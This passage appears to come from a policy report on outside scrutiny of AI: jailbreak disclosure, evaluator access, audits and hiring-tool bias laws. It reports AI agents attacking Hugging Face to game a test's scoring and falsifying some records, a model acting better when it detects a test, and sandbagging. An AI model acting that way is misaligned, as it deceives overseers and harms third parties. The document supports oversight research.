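Anthropic's public bounty is narrower. Its policy of 7 May 2026, published on HackerOne, covers flaws in infrastructure and code. Anthropic asks people who find a jailbreak to report it by email instead. It promises not to sue researchers who follow the policy, but keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether they acted in good faith, the same reservation Longpre and colleagues criticised two years earlier. The promise covers vulnerabilities found under the policy, so someone who emails a jailbreak cannot be sure it applies.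 Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it.

Both companies also run access programmes. OpenAI offers some researchers subsidised use of its models, but tells applicants it will reply only if it selects them. Anthropic has given selected researchers special access since 2022, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. These programmes help the researchers who get in, but a developer can leave out its critics without explaining why.

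On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which any company can adopt voluntarily. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour builds on the company's existing one for security research and on the Justice Department's promise not to prosecute such research. In May 2026 the safe-harbour field in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty was blank, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy mentions the safe harbour. On its vulnerability disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes hackers "acting in good faith" but makes no promise not to sue them, and refers readers to its bounty page for the rules.

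### How a model's flaw differs from a software bug

In June 2026 a single outside report led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply code to exploit one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They returned on 1 July.

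Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it called the jailbreak narrow and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do the same things. Whether or not Anthropic was right, the damage from the finding becoming known (D in the earlier inequality) was very large. A software maker with a comparable flaw in its product would normally have issued a patch and kept selling.

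Anthropic couldn't simply patch the model. The Decoder reports that the company has called making any model fully robust against jailbreaks "probably impossible". A developer can instead add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests, but these also block harmless requests that look similar. In its post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says it made them more cautious than those for earlier models. It also expected to block penetration testing, red-teaming and bug-bounty work until it had better ways to recognise trustworthy users. Protecting the model therefore also hinders people who test other organisations' systems.

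It is also harder to agree on how serious a model's flaw is. A patient's record either appears on a stranger's screen or it doesn't, but how bad a jailbreak is depends partly on what an attacker could already do without it. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with four components:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to use
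- how easily an attacker could discover it

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would score highly, but one that made a model do the same thing today would score 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

A shared scale could prevent some arguments like the one in June, but Anthropic wrote this scale with industry partners, and a developer that scores its own flaws has a reason to score them low. The draft limits this slightly by letting assessors raise the calculated score, for example when no repair is likely soon, but not lower it. Users also have no independent list of these flaws to consult. OpenAI assigns public catalogue numbers to security flaws in its products, but not to jailbreaks or other faults in a model's behaviour.

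The last component of the scale, ease of discovery, also affects publication. A jailbreak scores 0 on it if a trusted finder keeps the jailbreak confidential, and the maximum if it is public. Publishing a jailbreak therefore makes it more severe on this scale, and it may stay severe for a long time if the developer has no fix. Publication can also expose rival companies that have the same flaw and never received a report.

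Volkswagen could not quickly repair its immobilisers either, so this problem is not unique to AI. Many AI flaws are also quite safe to publish. If a model gives worse medical advice to patients with foreign names, attackers gain nothing from reading about it, and patients can protect themselves by seeking a second opinion. Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak could publish its existence, its severity and the developer's response, but keep the prompt secret. A single rule of waiting 90 days before publishing would warn patients too late and might not give the developer enough time to fix the jailbreak.

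Anthropic responded to the June episode by opening a channel on HackerOne for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and The Decoder reports that it was also setting up a team to monitor such reports around the clock. A developer that has seen how damaging an unexpected flaw can be has good reason to want to hear about the next one first. But Amazon was also a partner in Anthropic's security work, and a report from a company of its size was hard to ignore, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a stranger with the same finding.

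### Can registration separate research from misuse?

Developers have a serious reason for banning uninvited tests. Someone studying whether a model will help with a cyberattack types much the same things as someone planning one. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The company can't tell either from the conversation, and an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher.

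Suppose a developer's monitoring system flags 1,000 accounts for trying to get past safeguards, and 50 of them belong to researchers. Closing all 1,000 wrongly shuts out the researchers, but leaving them all open lets 950 people continue who may intend harm. If 40 of the researchers had registered their plans beforehand, the developer could check those accounts separately. Only 10 of the remaining 960, about 1%, would then belong to researchers.

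Longpre and colleagues described how this could work. Researchers would register before they started, giving their names, institution, account key, topic, timetable and any sensitive subjects they meant to raise. If the monitoring system flagged an unregistered account, the company could suspend it. If the account was registered, the company would check that the institution was real, the activity matched the plan, and the researcher had not published flaws without notice. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within about 30 days. An attacker could also register, but would need an institution to vouch for them and would have to keep to the plan.

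Anthropic's usage policy already offers verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved users can get looser safeguards. These programmes are for people who use Claude in their work rather than people who want to expose its faults, and Anthropic decides who qualifies. But if Anthropic can verify a penetration tester who wants help attacking a client's network, it could presumably verify a scientist who wants to test Claude.

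Registration would not help someone like Southen, who had no university backing when he examined Midjourney, or a patient who stumbles on a flaw in a hospital's chatbot without having planned to test it. They would depend on a quick and fair appeal. The developer would also learn from registration who its testers are, and could give them a more cautious version of the model than ordinary customers get. To prevent this, an outside body could hold the register and confirm a researcher's status only after the developer had flagged the account. A developer worried only about misuse should be able to accept this, since it would still have the information it needed before deciding whether to close an account.

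## How much do AI developers let invited evaluators see?

An evaluator invited by the developer has little reason to fear losing an account. But the developer chooses which model the evaluator tests, for how long, and often what the evaluator may publish. A large European bank cannot refuse a threat-led test, but AI developers mostly take part in evaluations by choice, so an evaluator who asks for too much may not be invited again.

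### Arranging an evaluation

An invited evaluation usually begins when a developer approaches a few outside organisations shortly before releasing a model. METR tests how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. An evaluator given that task starts from the developer's claims, much as in a checklist audit.

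The two sides then agree on which version of the model to test. An early version may differ from the one customers get, but problems in the final version may be found too late for the developer to fix them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers of its o3 model both early versions and release candidates.

Evaluators often get little time with a model. Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). Access did not seem to have improved by July 2026, when testers complained that they got days instead of weeks, and that they soon hit the usage limit because they shared a single connection to the model with other testers (Axios' *The people testing AI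 for danger can't keep up*).

Usage limits matter because some dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can run 500 attempts has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. With 3,000 attempts, the chance is 95%.

Brundage and colleagues found that some developers do not name the evaluators they have used. An evaluator's contract may also let the developer review the report before publication. In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems the assessors find before they are published (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This resembles coordinated disclosure and is reasonable if the time is limited.

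Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing windows and limited access. An evaluator can respond to that pressure without lying, by asking for less access, wording a finding more gently, or accepting a narrow scope without complaint. Outsiders would find any of these hard to detect.

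### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model from information about it and from time, and combine all three into levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black box" | Ask questions, read the answers and the model's reasoning, switch filters off, and try versions without safety training | Topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards, and the company's statements about its own tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
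| AL2, "grey box" | Also retrain the model on the evaluator's own data, and see how likely the model thought each possible next word was | Also the company's testing methods and the settings of the finished product | A large jump in ability |
| AL3, "white box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | A model whose release depends on the result |

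The first two levels allow at least 20 working days, and the third allows more.

If an evaluator asks a model how to make a dangerous virus more infectious and gets a refusal, the model may be unable to answer, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. The evaluator can rule out the filter by switching it off, and the safety training by testing a version of the model that never had it. If the model still fails, it may be "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. The evaluator may never be able to determine that from questions and answers alone, but has a better chance with access to retrain the model or look at its internal states.

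The levels also help interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum under the code, which treats 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. If they are right, a test lasting less than a week falls below even the lowest level, however much of the model the evaluator can see.

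They also consider AL2 the current state of the art, but this is generous. They combined examples from different projects, some from 2022 and 2023, and didn't require any single evaluator to have received everything on the list. However, they relied on public information, so developers may privately allow more access than they could count. They knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed commercial model.

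Government institutes have had some of the deepest access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked and their known weaknesses. The institutes found problems that the developers fixed before release. Developers may trust a government more than a small charity to protect secrets, and they have more to gain from a government's goodwill.

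Governments have their own priorities, though. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, but in 2025 the American government refocused CAISI on national security, including hidden weaknesses in rival countries' AI. CAISI would probably give low priority to testing for biased medical advice.

### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator can learn a great deal about one model and still misjudge the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far outsiders can trust an audit's conclusions.

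| Level | Typical length | The auditor's work | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests one system, reads selected documents and interviews key staff | Some mistakes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Tests key systems in more depth, repeats some of the company's own tests and examines how it makes decisions | More mistakes, with less reliance on the company's word |
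| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has white-box access and authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle mistakes and some deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Checks systems, computing hardware and management for active deception | Any significant deception |

For example, a developer may assure the auditor that the model under test is the one its customers use. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly has to trust this claim. At AAL-2, the auditor can build a statistical signature of the tested model's behaviour and compare it with that of the public product. At AAL-4, the auditor would also know what every large group of the company's chips was doing, so a secret model would be hard to hide.

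AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved by December 2025. Most evaluators fell well short of it because they had only ordinary users' access. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all leading developers and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with enough investment, whereas the top two levels still needed new technical methods.

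Staff of METR and Apollo, who would get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals, are among its many co-authors. They are also well placed to know what evaluators cannot currently check. A larger problem is that a higher level does not by itself make an auditor independent. An auditor who spends three years inside a company makes friends there and may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues propose separate protections against this, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with the companies they audit.

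### Why evaluators want to look inside

AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that this "evaluation awareness" makes black-box tests unreliable, since a model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real customers.

Its best evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3. The model sometimes took covert actions against its instructions. When researchers deleted the parts of its written reasoning that mentioned being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required special access, because ordinary users cannot edit a model's reasoning.

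Reading the reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8%. These internal signals are harder to interpret than a plain statement, and a model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour. But outsiders cannot investigate unspoken awareness themselves unless Anthropic shares the internal states too.

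Apollo Research therefore asked that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever a developer's own staff used to test a model, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This request is modest in one respect, because the developer has already built the tools. But it would not cover kinds of access the developer had never used, so a company that did little testing of its own would have to give outsiders little access.

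### What developers fear

Developers have good reasons to be careful with a product that may have cost hundreds of millions of pounds to build. The most thorough account of the dangers is Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and interviews with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and other organisations, and describes seven kinds of risk:

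- someone steals the model
- someone uses its answers to reconstruct its abilities in another model
- someone tampers with it
- someone learns how to bypass its safeguards
- an evaluator exposes secrets by accident
- an attacker steals an evaluator's login
- an evaluator's access continues after the work has ended

Some of these risks exist even at modest levels of access. An outsider who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out parts of its design. One who can retrain a model may discover how to remove its safeguards, and notes on the method would be valuable to a criminal. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

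Hurel and colleagues match each risk with precautions, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. They make developers responsible for some precautions and evaluators for others. Google's support for the project might have encouraged Hurel and colleagues to dwell on developers' worries, but they also accept that developers' caution can leave evaluators without the information they need.

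Charnock and colleagues think existing precautions can probably control most of these risks. An evaluator can send instructions to a model that stays on the developer's computers, or work in a secure room at the developer's office. A developer that still refuses may be more worried about embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues list harm to a company's reputation alongside leaks and misuse, but only leaks and misuse make the public less safe.

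A more ordinary objection is the work involved. Someone at the company has to set up the access, answer questions and redact documents, often in the weeks before a launch when engineers are busiest. Waiting 20 working days may also delay a release. If the developer keeps improving the model during that time, the evaluators will have tested something slightly different from what customers get. Agreeing standard terms in advance and starting the evaluation earlier would both save some of this effort.

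### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by running AI agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat began to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

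OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's premises, in three visits |
| Evidence | Over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions with their full reasoning |
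| Outside the scope | Earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |
| Payment | None, apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general account of the scope and terms |

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After a first report, the investigators had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back. After a second report pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of records. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, that mistake might have reached the public.

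The investigators' private report contained over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property, and withheld some numbers. But the public report opens with a statement that, apart from the omissions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This arrangement is clever because the investigators could have withheld that statement if OpenAI had cut too much. Other evaluators could copy the arrangement with little risk to a developer's secrets.

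In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with developers. The investigators knew that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, which affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report contains much that is unflattering to OpenAI, including the finding that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined. The admission is still worrying, because readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

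The scope was a more serious limit. The investigators could explain what the agents did, but they could not check whether OpenAI had responded well or whether its fixes would work. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

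That board has legal powers, but OpenAI let the investigators in voluntarily and gave them more time and data than it had first agreed to. So the episode is a good example of what a cooperative developer will allow, though a developer with more to hide could offer only two days.

### Tighter rules for dangerous tests

OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's. The accompanying technical report adds that the safeguards in the company's public products would have recognised the break-in as unsafe (OpenAI). OpenAI promised stronger barriers around its research computers, more monitoring of models' reasoning and a central team for handling incidents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models and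 had restricted the models' internet access.

Most of these measures concern OpenAI's own training and testing, but the same reasoning applies to outsiders who run hacking tests, because they also need a model with its safeguards switched off and may have weaker barriers than OpenAI did. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. A developer can therefore reasonably insist that outside evaluators run such tests behind barriers it has approved, or on its own computers.

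The drawback is that the developer may then see the test. If it keeps the questions, it could train the next model to answer them, and the evaluator would have to write new ones, which can be expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw for a hard hacking test can cost $50,000 to $100,000. One solution is an automatic monitor that stops a dangerous test, with records that the developer's security staff can open only after an alarm. The developer would still have to promise not to use those records for training, and somebody would have to check that it kept that promise.

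### Working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that tests of a finished model could never have caught the July break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The model responsible for much of the attack was one OpenAI used only internally. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to work inside developers throughout training, with the same access as employees.

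Anthropic had already pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company on 12 September. In November OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded assessments with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce has six weeks to review whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

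The programme falls short of the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access it gives as much more restricted than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but noticed that OpenAI linked the programme to a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He feared that OpenAI was backing away from the pledge, but hoped that the programme would be a step towards it.

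"Employee-level access" was a vague promise, since a new engineer and the head of safety see very different things. Apollo's earlier proposal, that evaluators get the same access as the company's own testers, would be easier to check. Four months inside a company is still a large improvement on one week with a shared connection. Apollo's work looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and depth, although it covers only one kind of risk.

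Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). If OpenAI refused to share something important, Apollo could presumably tell the public that there was a gap without revealing what was withheld. This gives OpenAI a reason to share more, but it can still decline to renew the arrangement after four months.

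### The fight over compulsory audits

A law could remove that choice. Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), point out that the public learned of the summer's break-ins only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's went unnoticed for months until the company searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Legislators have tried several times to require outside checks.

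| Law or proposal | Outside checks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | An independent audit every year from 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory audit in the final law | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with two exceptions | Published in July 2025; signing is voluntary |
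| FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill | Checks by licensed private organisations | Before Congress in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Evaluators would not need a licence | Leaked in October 2026 |

**SB 1047** had the strongest clause, which would have required the makers of the most expensive models to hire an auditor every year to check whether they were meeting the bill's safety duties, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. But each developer would have chosen and paid its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors missed most violations.

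OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In a letter of August 2024, OpenAI argued mainly that the federal government should regulate such risks, so it was objecting to the whole bill more than to audits. Anthropic asked for changes, including reducing the state's power to act before harm had occurred and dropping a planned new agency. Legislators accepted several of its requests but kept the audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

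SB 53 followed a year later. One draft required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU code or made a testing agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The final law requires a large developer to publish its approach to outside assessment and, when it releases a new model, to state how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, but a developer that used none must say so, which is useful to customers who read these documents.

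New York's RAISE Act similarly lost its requirement for an annual independent audit before the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of the amended act, while calling for a national law.

The reasonable objections to compulsory audits now are arguments for a later start date, which the draft of SB 53 had. Few organisations can do the work, standards are new, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise. A developer forced to hire an auditor next month might get a certificate that reassured people without good reason. A fixed date four or five years away would have given evaluators a reason to train staff, but the clause was removed.

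The **EU code of practice** goes further than either state's law. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", before release. They can skip this evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through it, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. They must also give some independent evaluators free access after release, and must not retaliate against those who test in good faith.

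Both exceptions are sensible in principle. A minor update doesn't need a full evaluation, and a company can't hire experts if none are available. But the developer makes the first comparison between its new model and the old one, before outsiders have tested the new one. A developer might also fail to find an evaluator because it offered only a week and a restrictive contract. European officials could check for this by asking to see the terms that evaluators had turned down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the underlying law.

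The **FRONTIER Act** would have the government license private organisations to judge whether a developer's safety measures keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect this to create a market for the work, as happened with financial auditing, and to help insurers judge the risks. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. But financial auditors have missed enormous frauds at companies that paid them well. A licence would help most if the government could take it away from an organisation that repeatedly missed serious problems.

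Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026, after the company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. Evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part about state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

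If evaluators didn't need licences, new ones could start work quickly, which matters because there are so few, and governments couldn't use licensing to exclude evaluators they disliked. But if developers could choose their evaluators, they could pick whoever asked the fewest questions. Evaluators would then depend on developers' goodwill as much as they do now, even if evaluation were compulsory. A law could prevent this without requiring licences by letting a public body assign the evaluator, or by giving every evaluator a right to the same access as the developer's own testers.

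## What do organisations that use AI do when they must be audited?

While legislators debated compulsory audits of AI developers, New York City was already requiring audits of some organisations that use AI. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants or candidates for promotion with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

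These employers are deployers, and most of them lease the tool from a vendor, so they can't inspect or retrain the model themselves. They still have to obey discrimination law, just as a hospital that buys an AI tool remains responsible for its patients' safety. But an employer can argue that the audit law doesn't apply because its software only helps human recruiters. Developers mostly lack such an argument, since a company like OpenAI can hardly deny that it has built a model.

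### What a bias audit computes

Suppose a tool chooses 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. If the tool gives scores instead of choosing people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The law does not cover age or disability.

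American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in this example would have to choose 40 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. If the tool had chosen 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would again be 0.6, but chance could easily explain the difference. If the tool had chosen 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, the ratio would be a reassuring 0.92, even though the tool would have rejected women five times as often as men.

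Combining results for different jobs can also hide discrimination. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. For example, a tool might choose 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men for engineering jobs, and 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for office jobs. The ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.6 for each job, but 1.0 when the jobs are combined, because the tool chooses 80 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men.

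These audits don't require anyone to test the tool adversarially. Auditors mostly work from records of past applicants, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An adversarial tester would instead submit identical CVs under different names, or add a gap for illness to one of them, and compare the scores.

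Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington ran a test of this kind in 2024. They changed the names on real CVs and had three language models rank them for real job advertisements. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons, and women's names in only 11%. Anyone could download these models, but outsiders can rarely run such a test on the finished products that employers use.

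### 391 employers and 18 reports

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

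The other 253 may not have broken the law, because an employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer that gives the software's score half the weight in its decisions therefore needs an audit, but one that uses identical software and says that interviews count for more than the score does not.

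Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. An employer with no report on its website may have no AI hiring tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have concluded that it is exempt. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have put the report where nobody can find it, or have an audit it would rather not publish. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

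The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but complied by choosing not to use them for jobs in New York.

The published results were suspiciously good, with only 9 of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall short of that figure. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Wright's team knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

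Not publishing could make legal sense. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, and the city was unlikely to impose it. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination case. Companies that avoid written reports after a breach have the same fear, but this law requires employers to publish the damaging document on their own websites.

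Another possible and more innocent explanation is that employers with fairer tools were more willing to commission an audit. The study cannot separate the two explanations, and it covers only the law's first months and employers that hire Cornell graduates.

The legal risk of publishing a bad ratio has since changed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give less priority to "disparate impact", the legal principle that a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its results even if nobody meant to discriminate. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls this an attack on a foundational civil rights protection. If employers stayed quiet mainly because they feared that agency, more of them should now be willing to publish. But rejected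 applicants can still sue, and some states have become stricter. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

### Who checks the employers?

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by waiting for complaints. In a review published in December 2025, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective".

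The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline and pretended to have complaints about hiring tools. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt). Even a perfect hotline might not have received many complaints, because applicants rejected by software usually get the same email as other rejected applicants.

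The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the auditor's independence and the data used. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, which were probably among the employers most willing to comply.

Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts and ask some employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to look fully into the 17 potential violations. It said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance.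 Limited resources are a fair reason, but the lack of evidence is a weak one, since a department that relies on complaints and receives few is unlikely to see such evidence.

The department has since become more ambitious. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine set out a strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before the City Council's October 2026 hearing on AI.

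The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)). That law does not change the definition in Local Law 144, so a private employer can still decide that it is exempt without telling anyone. If employers had to publish that decision and the reason for it, the department could check some of those that now disclose nothing. California's SB 53 already places a similar duty on developers that use no outside evaluators.

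Lawyers are preparing employers for closer inspection. DLA Piper suggests that outside counsel carry out a "privileged review" of existing bias audits, so that an employer can find gaps without creating a document it may have to hand over.

### What public naming can do

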